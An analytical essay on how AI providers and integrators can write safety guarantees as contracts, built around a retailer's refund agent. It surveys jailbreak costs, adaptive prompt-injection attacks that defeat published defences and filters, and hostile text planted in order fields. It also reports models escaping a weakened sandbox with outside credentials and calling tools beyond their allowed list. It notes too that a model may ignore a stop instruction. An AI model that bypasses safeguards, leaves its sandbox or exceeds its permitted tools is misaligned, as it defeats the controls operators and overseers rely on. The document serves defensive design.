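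OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers both ordinary use and robustness to attack. To forecast ordinary use, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that 8.6 turns in 100,000 would violate its harassment policy. To measure robustness, it tested the model against simulated attackers that adapted over several turns, and reported the worst case. OpenAI later wrote that the same model refused only 59% of requests in a set of cyber tests designed to get around its refusals. The harassment and cyber results are not directly comparable because they cover different subjects, but an integrator could not have predicted the second from the first.

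### Three sources of hostile text

| Hostile party | What it controls | Assumption of the refund agent that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Its own messages | Customers write like the provider's testers |
| Author of planted text | A document, web page or order field that the model reads | Customers' text reaches the model only as customer messages |
| Integrator | The system prompt, the tools and the conversation history | The system prompt states the $100 limit, and the retailer uses the model only for customer service |

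A retailer can still meet its conditions when a customer is hostile, so the model's failure on a $400 request can count against the provider. A provider that doesn't want to bear this risk has to add an assumption about how customers behave, which no retailer can enforce. Researchers call an input that gets a model past its safeguards a jailbreak.

Planted text, or indirect prompt injection, reaches the model through something it looks up, such as the delivery note. On a marketplace, a seller could also harm customers by writing in a product description that the agent must refuse refunds. The agent would read this when it fetched the order. The refund contract mentions only customers' text, so the provider should extend the condition to text from anyone outside the retailer.

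A hostile integrator might be a fraudster who opened an account in a shop's name, or a thief with the retailer's access key. The provider relies on the integrator to check most of the assumptions. Account checks and bans can reduce the risk, but a guarantee that protects outsiders, such as a promise that the model will not help with cyberattacks, should not depend on conditions that only the integrator can observe.

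### How much effort attackers need

Most of the evidence concerns requests for help with weapons or hacking, where providers have concentrated their defences. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records how long expert testers took to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, they took 10 minutes against one leading model and over seven hours against another released six months later. They used a publicly known weakness against the earlier model but needed a new attack for the later one. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

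Protection against jailbreaks varies by subject as well as by model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes improvements in resistance mainly to companies' work on safeguards. A shop's refund rules don't get that work, so the ten-minute figure is probably the better guide for the retailer.

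In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured effort in dollars. They assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models, and 500 that experts assembled.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
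|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none | none | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | none | over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The attacks could alter any part of the input, including the system prompt, so the costs are a better estimate for an attacker with a developer's account than for a customer in a shop's chat window. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies.

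Adaptive attacks, which are tuned to a specific defence, can succeed far more often than the defence's original tests suggested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence against planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people broke every defence they faced. They succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure the cost, so their rates describe what is possible rather than what a typical fraudster would achieve.

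Providers report rapid progress against planted instructions. On OpenAI's tests with known attacks on search and function calls, the score rose from 42% for GPT-5.1 to 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Against GPT-Red, a stronger, automated attacker, OpenAI reports an increase from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, and a score of 99.99% when users themselves try to override higher-priority instructions. However, OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences trained on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones. OpenAI's training is more demanding because the attacker improves too, but Astra may still score lower against a different kind of attacker.

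### Promising less, or limiting the attacker

The provider could assume nothing about customers, but then it could promise little besides facts about the service, such as the format of a refund request. These facts could form a strong contract for every deployment, with the measured failure rate in a weak contract for ordinary customers. The retailer would then have to design its payment software as if a thief were writing the model's refund requests. That is sensible, but it gives the retailer little reason to pay for a more robust model.

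Another repair is to keep a useful guarantee and limit the attacker instead. A threat model describes who the attacker is and what they can see and do. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, allows its attacker up to ten rounds of queries to the defended agent, without access to the model's internals. In a contract, these limits become assumptions:

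> The attacker is a customer with one account, sees only the agent's replies, and sends at most 20 messages a day for 30 days. The chance that this attacker obtains an improper refund is at most 5%.

To support this, the provider could hire 60 skilled testers and give each the full 600 messages. If none succeeded, the rule of three would put the success rate below 5%. Each tester counts as one trial because a tester's messages build on each other, and the bound covers only attackers as skilled as the testers. Even so, if 100 customers try independently and each has a 5% chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed and can tell the others.

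The number of tries matters even against a strong defence. If a defence blocks 99.79% of attacks, each attack has a 0.21% chance of success. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and about a 50% chance in 330. OpenAI's worst-case measure for jailbreaks accounts for repeated tries by counting the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

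The retailer can count messages per account, but it may not know that one person has 30 accounts. An attacker can also buy access to the same model, imitate the retailer's agent and practise on the imitation before sending the retailer a message. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* includes a similar attacker, who reuses attacks developed on another agent without querying the target. A limit on attempts therefore protects the retailer only if practice on other systems doesn't carry over to its own.

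Keeping a defence secret is a poor substitute for setting limits. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence that depended on a hidden prompt. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

### Promising a cost to the attacker

The provider could promise that an attack takes at least a certain amount of effort, instead of promising a failure rate. OpenAI takes roughly this view in its GPT-5.6 card. The company accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. In May 2025, AISI published an example safety case for misuse safeguards, in which a hypothetical developer estimates how much effort an attacker needs and then how much misuse that effort would deter.

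If a working attack costs $14,000 and each use brings in $100, a thief must use it more than 140 times to profit. The retailer can therefore make the attack unprofitable by detecting and blocking it within, say, 50 refunds. The cost guarantee then needs an assumption about how quickly the retailer reacts. A $58 attack would be profitable from the first refund, and someone who wants to build a weapon may not care about profit.

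Attacks can also become easier after the provider has published how much effort they take. One attacker may find an attack and share it with others. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems and could replace hours of expert work with computing time.

OpenAI argues that cyberattacks need dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each turn needs a separate jailbreak. Effort rises exponentially only if a blocked turn sends the attacker back to the beginning. Suppose a task takes 20 turns and each attempt at a turn succeeds half the time. An attacker who can retry a blocked turn needs about 40 attempts on average, while one who has to start again after every failure needs about a million runs (2²⁰). To force a restart, the provider has to end the session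 when it blocks a turn and stop the attacker from resuming the work under another account.

Testing gives only an upper bound on the effort needed to break a model. If testers break it in seven hours, the easiest attack takes at most seven hours of their time, and someone may know a quicker one. A guarantee requires a lower bound that holds for every attack, including those that nobody has thought of.

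### Why cryptographers can promise more

Cryptographers use assume-guarantee contracts to make promises that hold against hostile users. A typical guarantee is that any attacker who computes for at most t steps and makes at most q queries will break the scheme with probability at most ε. Cryptographers support this by proving that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, that nobody has solved efficiently. The guarantee therefore assumes that the problem is hard, which nobody has proved.

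The defender can also choose the safety margin by setting the key length. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A million machines, each trying a trillion keys a second, would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the time.

Nobody has a comparable result for language models. A model's behaviour comes from training, and no one knows of a hard problem that an attacker would have to solve to find a bad prompt. Providers also have no equivalent of key length that they could increase to multiply an attacker's work by a known factor. Cryptographers also need an exact definition of a break. "A request above $100" is an exact condition, but whether a refund is improper depends on facts outside the conversation.

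The existing theory is discouraging. Wolf and colleagues argued in 2023 that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will make that behaviour likely. Their result does not establish how hard that prompt is to find, so finding it could be very difficult.

Some widely used ciphers have no proof of the kind described above either. People trust AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, because cryptographers have attacked it in public since the late 1990s, and the best published attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key takes almost as much work as trying every key. Safeguards for language models could in principle earn trust in the same way. But Nasr and colleagues studied 12 defences that failed soon after publication. They also distinguish attacks that take a few days on ordinary graphics processors from attacks that are cryptographically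 hard. Providers replace their models every few months, so each new version has to build its record from the beginning.

### Moving the guarantee out of the model

The retailer's limiter only compares two numbers, and nothing a customer writes can change that comparison, so its guarantee doesn't depend on a hardness result. As long as the limiter records earlier refunds, its cap holds even if an attacker fully controls the model's requests. The limiter does not protect against a hostile integrator, who can rewrite it, or against a customer who lies about a broken parcel.

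This works because a refund is an action that passes through other software. Limits on an agent's tools can protect the retailer in the same way, but they do not help when the harm lies in the words of a reply, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Usually another model checks the reply. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biological content and 80.6% of high-risk cyber content. Attackers can also target the filter. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters that screen for planted instructions, and their adaptive attacks got past three more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

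## How can tools, permissions and autonomy be written as assumptions?

Limits like the retailer's cap matter because tools turn a model's mistakes into actions. In a plain chat, a wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. If the model wrongly tells a customer that the shop owes her $80, staff can still refuse to pay. If the model has a refund tool, the scaffold pays her within seconds. A model with the same error rate would do more damage with a tool that deletes files or pays suppliers.

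A failure rate therefore limits the retailer's losses only if something also limits what one failure can cost:

expected loss ≤ conversations × failure rate × largest loss in one conversation.

Suppose the retailer has a million conversations a year, and the provider measures that the model requests an improper refund in one in 10,000. If the retailer caps the loss from each conversation at $100, it should expect to lose at most $10,000 a year. Without that cap, which only the retailer can set, the failure rate doesn't limit the expected loss.

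The tools also determine which failures are possible. Suppose the provider tested the model with order lookup and refunds, and the retailer adds a tool for sending email. The model could now send one customer's address to another, which it could not do in the provider's tests. The assumption therefore has to list every tool. Even a complete list does little to limit what the model can do if it includes a tool that runs code the model writes, because that code can read files, send messages or delete records. For that tool, the contract has to specify which files, networks and passwords the code can reach.

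### The refund agent's clause

The provider and the retailer could write the assumption as follows, with numbers that suit this shop:

> 1. **Tools.** The scaffold lets the model look up orders and request refunds, and refuses to run any other call.
> 2. **Spending.** The payment software pays at most $100 per conversation and per order, counting earlier refunds, and at most $10,000 a day.
> 3. **Data.** Order lookup returns only the logged-in customer's orders and never a card number. Text from anyone outside the retailer never enters the system prompt.
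> 4. **Approval.** A staff member approves every refund above $50 before payment, and staff reject at least 90 of the 100 improper requests that the retailer plants each month. A staff member takes over the conversation after ten tool calls, after 15 minutes or at the first rejected refund.
> 5. **Logging.** Software outside the model records each tool call, its result, any approval and the model version, and keeps the records for a year.
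> 6. **Stopping.** Any shift manager can block all refunds within ten seconds with a switch in the payment software. The retailer tests the switch every month. If the log or the limiter stops working, the payment software pays nothing.

The guarantee would be that, under these conditions, the model requests an improper refund in at most one conversation in 10,000.

The approval step halves the bound on losses. An improper refund of $50 or less costs at most $50. Staff miss about one in ten larger ones, so these cost at most $10 each on average. A hundred improper requests a year should cost at most $5,000, if staff catch real fraud as often as planted errors. The daily limit limits losses when the failure rate no longer applies, such as when an attack spreads on a forum.

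The switch has to act on the payment software because the model may not follow an instruction to stop. The log has to include what each tool returned so that a monitor such as ContrAgent can separate the model's faults from the retailer's.

A time limit can be useful even for a refund agent. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe two agents in a research system that kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Their contract for an agent has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource budgets, a time limit, success criteria and conditions that end the work, including cancellation from outside. They compared eight widely used agent frameworks. All could limit steps and running time, but none had built-in budgets in money, so an integrator has to write that limit itself.

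Such limits need exact wording. In Ye and Tan's definitions, an agent respects its budget if it uses no more than the budget, but the contract counts as violated once use reaches the budget. An agent that spends exactly $100 of $100 therefore respects its budget and violates its contract. The wording "at most $100" makes clear that the refund agent may spend exactly $100. Checking before payment also prevents an overshoot, which is harder with a token budget because the number of tokens a call uses is known only afterwards.

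### Limits that change with conditions

A fixed clause treats a quiet Tuesday and a wave of fraud alike. Bensalem and colleagues, who proposed the three-layer architecture for agents, make the limits depend on current conditions. They define an autonomy envelope

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H),

where ŵ is the system's estimate of the state of the world, L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted tools and actions, and H is the longest the agent may run before a check. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

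| Conditions (ŵ) | Autonomy (L) | Permitted tools (Π) | Run before a check (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Staff approve refunds above $50 | Lookup and refund | Ten tool calls |
| Twice the usual number of refunds in an hour | Staff approve every refund | Lookup and refund | Five tool calls |
| Order database unavailable | Staff handle all requests | None | None |

The envelope must not widen when conditions get worse. This rule is easy to test because the retailer can simulate each condition and see what the software still permits. But ŵ is an estimate, and a patient fraudster who keeps refunds just below the trigger will leave the envelope at its widest.

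Tests of a wider envelope don't automatically cover a narrower one. A model that loses its refund tool might still promise the customer a refund, and the customer might hold the shop to it. The provider should test the model under the conditions in each row of the table.

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, uses the similar name "operating envelope" for a periodically revised document that sets limits on response time, tokens, tool calls and cost, along with absolute prohibitions. Song keeps this document separate from the contract on the agent's behaviour, which refers to it by exact version number. This helps when several agents share the same limits, or when limits change more often than the required behaviour. The retailer could raise its daily total before Christmas without rewriting the clause on approvals. Someone would still have to update the version number in the contract,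 and this edit can alert the provider.

Song's document can set the widest limits the retailer will ever allow, and the autonomy envelope can vary within them from hour to hour. If a new version only tightens the limits, the bound on losses still holds. If it loosens them, the retailer has to recalculate its losses, and if it adds a tool, the provider has to test the model again.

Song also proposes that when one agent passes work to another, the second agent may do only what both the first agent and the original customer were allowed to do. Software outside the models determines these permissions at each step. Without this rule, the refund agent could get around its own limits by asking a less restricted agent for help.

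For prohibitions, Song requires an agent to pass all k trials of a scenario. By the rule of three, ten clean trials are weak evidence of a low failure rate, so an absolute prohibition must be enforced by software that blocks the action, which Song also requires. The paper, by one independent researcher, includes no controlled experiment, so nobody yet knows whether the method reduces failures.

### Are levels of autonomy precise enough to test?

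Bensalem and colleagues do not define a scale for L. Two scales that other researchers published in 2025 show the difficulty of defining one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang named five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Mitchell and colleagues ranked systems by how much of the program the model controls, from a model that only processes text, through one that chooses tools and decides when to continue, to one that writes and runs its own code.

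A tester would struggle to apply the user-role scale to the refund agent. The retailer's staff are approvers for a $60 refund and observers for a $40 one, so a single conversation can involve two levels. Whether a user is a collaborator or a consultant depends on how much of the planning they do, which is hard to measure.

The program-based scale is easier to test because an engineer can read the scaffold and see what the model decides. But the refund agent would have the same level whether its limit were $100 or $100,000. A contract that gave only a level from either scale would leave out what determines the retailer's losses. In the table above, L works because it specifies which refunds need approval, and a tester can check those against the payment log.

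### Asked, checked or impossible

The retailer can enforce the same limit in different ways. It can write "never refund more than $100" in the system prompt, have the limiter reject larger requests, or give the model a refund tool that has no field for an amount, with the payment software taking the sum from the order record. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, rank constraints on this ladder:

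| Level | What enforces the constraint | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The program asks the model to comply | The model errs, or planted text overrides the request |
| Code-checked | The program tests the reply and rejects or repairs it | The check has a bug |
| Capability-bound | The model has no means of breaking it | It should not fail |

A study of 40 popular open-source agent systems, including coding agents, personal assistants and trading agents, found 496 call sites, places where the program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. Of the outputs, 48% could decide what the program did next or run as code, and 73% of those were not seen by anyone.

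Weng and colleagues judged whether each call site had the checks it needed by comparing two contracts. One AI agent read the code and described what the call had to achieve, but not how the code did it. A second agent saw only this description and derived the constraints that the call needed. A third extracted the constraints that the code actually enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Keeping the second agent away from the code matters because nothing in the code shows that a check is missing, and someone who reads the code first may overlook the same things as its programmers.

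The programs enforced 78% of their constraints in code. But among constraints on the request to the model, 67% were stated only in the prompt. Many of these were easy to check. One trading agent asks the model for at most eight indicators with exact names, but the program never counts them.

The systems did worse when compared with the expected contracts, failing to meet 63% of the constraints, usually because a check covered only some values or some paths through the program. Although 82% of call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 26 of the 492 that could be judged (5.3%) met their whole contract. Of the constraints that needed a capability boundary, 25% had one.

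In all five trials, the JARVIS system ran a tool outside the list it had offered, because the model had invented a name that happened to exist in the full catalogue. The refund clause therefore requires the scaffold to offer only two tools and to refuse calls to any others. In Skyvern, a policy check correctly rejected a click every time, but the code that performed the click never read the result. An optional safety check in Google's Gemini CLI approved an action if the checking model returned nothing, returned something unreadable or could not be reached. A similar fault would make the retailer's limiter useless, so the clause requires the payment software to pay nothing when the limiter stops working.

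The 5.3% figure is low partly because a call had to meet every expected constraint, and there were typically about four. If each had a 37% chance of being met, independently of the others, only about 2% of calls would meet all four. The expected contracts are also a matter of judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol ran all four agents, and three of the researchers reviewed the results. Two of them judged every expected constraint without seeing the code and almost always agreed, but they were approving an agent's proposals, which is easier than writing the constraints independently. Weng and colleagues accept that other analysts might have chosen slightly different constraints.

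Of 1,697 gaps, 83% also had no route to a harmful action, often because another check stopped the bad value. The researchers traced 114 gaps to 60 distinct weaknesses and made 38 of them cause a failure, 36 with a real model. In every case, a small code change stopped the original attack, and in 23 cases it closed the weakness completely. Just labelling outside text as untrusted gave inconsistent results.

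The trials failed to trigger 22 weaknesses, 15 of them because the model or its host declined to produce the harmful value. An integrator that relies on such refusals can lose its protection when it changes models, while a check in its own code stays in place. The trials used a single model, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often they would happen with each system's usual model.

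### A proof with every tool call

Some limits are harder to turn into code than a cap on refunds. A travel budget, for example, has to allow for fees and price changes that the agent may not see. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to supply, with every tool call, a mathematical proof that the call keeps within the agreed limits. A program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct, and checking a proof is quick even when finding it is hard.

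In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. This hotel has no recorded rating, so there is no valid proof that the booking is allowed, and the Airlock blocks it. Later an email tells the agent to send the passport to a fake visa office, and the Airlock blocks that too. It can block both actions without detecting the bribe or the planted instruction.

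For a tool call with input i, let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call made in state s could lead to state s′, either during the call or at its end. D is a model of the tool, written in advance. Let C(s) mean that state s is within the limits. For every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove two things:

- there is some s′ with D(i, s, s′);
- C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).

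Suppose the agent has committed €900. It can prove that a booking capped at €1,000 is safe, because the total cannot exceed €1,900, but it cannot prove this for a booking capped at €1,200, because the total could reach €2,100. The first condition prevents vacuous satisfaction. Without it, the Airlock would run any call for which D includes no outcomes.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits then hold at every moment of the contract, whatever the agent does, even if it is malicious. They also provide a version of their proofs that a computer has checked. The result depends on assumptions about everything except the agent, and each could fail in the retailer's shop:

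| Assumption | Possible failure for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The Airlock runs as specified | An update lets a refund start before the check ends |
| The tool models cover every possible effect | The payment service retries after a network error and pays twice |
| The records match the world | The database lists a delivered parcel as lost |
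| The formal limits capture what the retailer wants | The limit applies per order, and a fraudster places 30 orders |
| The agent has no other way to act | An old access key lets it call the payment service directly |

With this design, the retailer's limits no longer depend on the provider's failure rate. That rate still affects how useful the agent is, because a model that cannot find proofs pays no refunds, even to customers who are owed one.

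The proofs cannot establish whether a parcel arrived broken. For such questions, the parties agree in advance on an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and treat its recorded answer as the truth. The agent can then prove that the expert judged the parcel broken, but the expert can be wrong, or a customer can send it a misleading photograph. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this risk for hotel descriptions written to win a good rating. When the expert is a language model, the guarantee therefore still depends on that model's failure rate.

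The method has not yet been evaluated in practice, and nobody has measured how often agents would find proofs in time, what resources the search would take, or how often a formal contract would miss what its parties meant. One of the paper's examples is a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. A limiter that tracks earlier payments enforces a $100 cap on refunds with far less work than this method.

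## How far can a provider enforce its conditions?

A provider can use software to guard against the retailer's mistakes, just as the retailer's limiter stops some of the model's mistakes from doing harm. Suppose the refund guarantee covers only system prompts of fewer than 2,000 words. The provider could state this in its documentation and rely on integrators to read it, or it could have its server reject longer prompts. With the server check, the retailer would get an error message the first time it sent a prompt that was too long, so it could not break the condition unnoticed.

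Let A₁ be the part of the assumption that the provider's interface enforces and A₂ the rest, so that A = A₁ ∩ A₂. Let I be the set of runs that the interface permits. If

I ⊆ A₁,

then no integrator can leave A₁, and the retailer's safety case has to support only A₂. In an earlier example, ten conditions that each failed in 0.2% of conversations could put 2% of conversations outside the assumption. If the provider enforces three of the ten, at most 1.4% remain.

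Strict enforcement of a length limit may block a 2,100-word prompt that the model would handle well. A retailer with a 5,000-word prompt may also prefer a model without the guarantee to no model at all. The provider could instead accept such requests and mark each reply as outside the guarantee, which would make violations visible but not prevent them.

### Fixed versions, locked settings and ranked instructions

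Integrators can name an exact model version, but a different model sometimes replies. Claude Fable 5.2 has classifiers that block penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), the writing of exploits (programs that use a security flaw) and most biology research. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), older models answer the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

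If the retailer sells home medical tests, a customer's question could trigger the biology filter, and Opus 5 might then decide on the refund. A guarantee measured on Fable alone would not cover that decision. The provider should test with the fallback switched on, and each reply should include the name of the model that wrote it. When Anthropic introduced the fallback in June 2026, press reports disagreed about whether users would be told. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* implies that they get a notice, while TechSpot describes the switch as silent.

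A provider can also remove an option that integrators had. An integrator's software normally sends the whole conversation back through the provider's API with each new message, so it can alter what the model said earlier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that new API accounts could no longer edit the earlier conversation while keeping the transcript of the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic extended the restriction to all API accounts with Fable 5.2. It wanted to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning, but the same restriction could partly support an assumption that the conversation history is genuine. The support would only be partial because an integrator can presumably still edit the history if it deletes the reasoning.

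A provider can also rank instructions, which is a softer control. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, the integrator's instructions second and the user's third. A system prompt that tells the model to ignore a top-level rule should have no effect. But the model learns this ranking in training, so the ranking is a guarantee with a failure rate. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on OpenAI's tests, or one failure in 10,000 attempts, and those tests concerned users, who control much less of the input than an integrator does.

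### Filters, hosted tools and uploaded data

An integrator cannot alter a filter that runs on the provider's servers. OpenAI uses filters to back up the model's own refusals, which are not enough alone. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around its cyber refusals, a rate that may not stop an attacker who can keep trying.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, and halts work that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the programming agent Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the work continues. Through the API, the task stops. The retailer's scaffold therefore needs to handle refund conversations that end halfway, for example by passing them to staff.

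A provider that hosts the tools can control what they reach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes agents that attack a customer's web application to find its weaknesses. OpenAI runs these assessments in isolated environments and limits which applications the agents can reach. It could not control the retailer's refund tool this way, because that tool runs on the retailer's computers.

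Anthropic goes further with Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses and suggests fixes. Through it, enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2, the version of the model with fewer safeguards, without passing the checks that Anthropic otherwise requires. Anthropic presumably accepts this because it wrote the scaffold and knows what the product uses the model for.

An isolated environment helps only if the model stays inside it. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in an environment it had deliberately weakened, and the model could complete most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5 in 39%. These rates measure how readily a model leaves, so they are little evidence of how strong Anthropic's real barriers are.

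Providers that offer fine-tuning can screen the data that customers upload. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said it would check training data with its moderation filter and GPT-4. Such screening is weak, since Wang and colleagues damaged models' refusals with data that a content filter did not flag. A provider that also hosts the tuned model can test it and refuse to run it if it fails.

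### Identity checks, rate limits and closed accounts

A rate limit could enforce the earlier assumption that an attacker sends at most 20 messages a day, but only per account. According to Anthropic, distillers who copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts. It reports that the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the data collected grows in proportion to the number of accounts, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many accounts to make up the loss.

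Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security professionals that it released in November 2026. The identity checks establish who opened an account, but a thief with a stolen access key still passes as the owner.

Providers usually close an account after some harm has occurred. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over about the next ten days, it traced the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Those ten days exclude the time before detection, which matters more for a guarantee and which providers seldom publish. Some providers publish how many accounts they have closed, but readers can't infer from that how many abusive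 accounts are still open.

If one fraudster misuses the refund agent, closing the retailer's account would cut off every honest customer too. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore let integrators attach an anonymous end-user identifier to each request, so the provider can single out one person. The provider has to trust the identifier that the integrator supplies.

### Access tiers as different contracts

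Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, in September 2026. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted organisations. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers for security professionals.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of the tiers in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten multistage hacking challenges under each set of filters. The last row of the table uses the success rate without any safeguards, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) describes as equivalent to the highest tier.

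| Access | Who qualifies | Cyber work allowed | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Code review, known repairs, finding flaws in one's own source code | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Teams protecting their own systems, and some smaller firms and individual researchers | Also malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations only, for systems they have permission to test | Also penetration tests and simulated attacks, but not ransomware | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
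| Specialized | Organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Also tests of power grids, telecom networks and similar systems | not reported | 67.6% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because repeated attempts at one challenge may not be independent trials. If each challenge counts as one trial, the ten blocks are compatible with a filter that misses up to 26% of such challenges.

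Each tier is a separate contract. Red Team customers must test only systems they have permission to test, but Anthropic can't normally tell from a request whether they have it. Anthropic therefore replaces a filter that would prevent violations with identity checks and monitoring that may reveal them. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters.

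No access tier is better for everybody. A company that fears an attack needs a guarantee that the model will not carry one out. The general-access contract gives the strongest guarantee of this and assumes the least about the customer, so in this respect it refines the other tiers' contracts. But a security tester needs a guarantee that the model will complete an authorised test, which the general-access contract does not offer.

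OpenAI limits Astra's cyber abilities in a similar way. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the version for general release reviews and repairs code but refuses tasks such as writing a trial exploit. Verified defenders can apply to OpenAI's Daybreak programme. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Daybreak's Blue tier gave access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the system's cyber filters, and its Red tier to a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber in November. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, so tests of Astra would be poor evidence about the model Red customers use.

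OpenAI also assigns some limits without an application. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. An integrator would need to know which behaviour applies to its account before relying on published results.

### Four ways of supplying a model

Which controls a provider keeps depends on who runs the model. When another company's cloud hosts it, the provider can keep some controls by agreement. Mythos 5.2 became available on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work, in December 2026. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that customers there still have to pass Anthropic's verification. Some providers also let customers run a model on their own hardware, as Google does with Gemini. If a model's weights are open, anyone can download the model and change it.

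| Means | Provider's API | Another company's cloud | Customer's own hardware | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Yes | Yes, by agreement | Yes, if the provider seals the software | No, but a hash reveals changes |
| Locked settings | Yes | Yes, if the cloud applies them | Only in sealed software | No |
| Instruction ranking | Yes, with some failures | The same | The same, unless the customer retrains the model | Until someone trains it away |
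| Filters | Yes | Yes, by agreement | Only in sealed software | Only if the user chooses to run them |
| Hosted tools | Yes | Some | No | No |
| Screening of fine-tuning data | Yes | The cloud company can do it | Only in sealed software | No |
| Identity checks | Yes | Yes, by either company | At the sale | At the download, if at all |
| Rate limits and account closure | Yes | Yes, by either company | Perhaps an expiring licence | No |
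| Ability left out in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone trains it in |

"Sealed" software is software that the customer cannot alter, for example because it runs in the attested hardware that Jin and colleagues used for safety filters. The control in the last row depends least on how the model is supplied. Anthropic limited the gains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 made during training in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. It says their performance in those areas stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5.

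### What happens outside the interface

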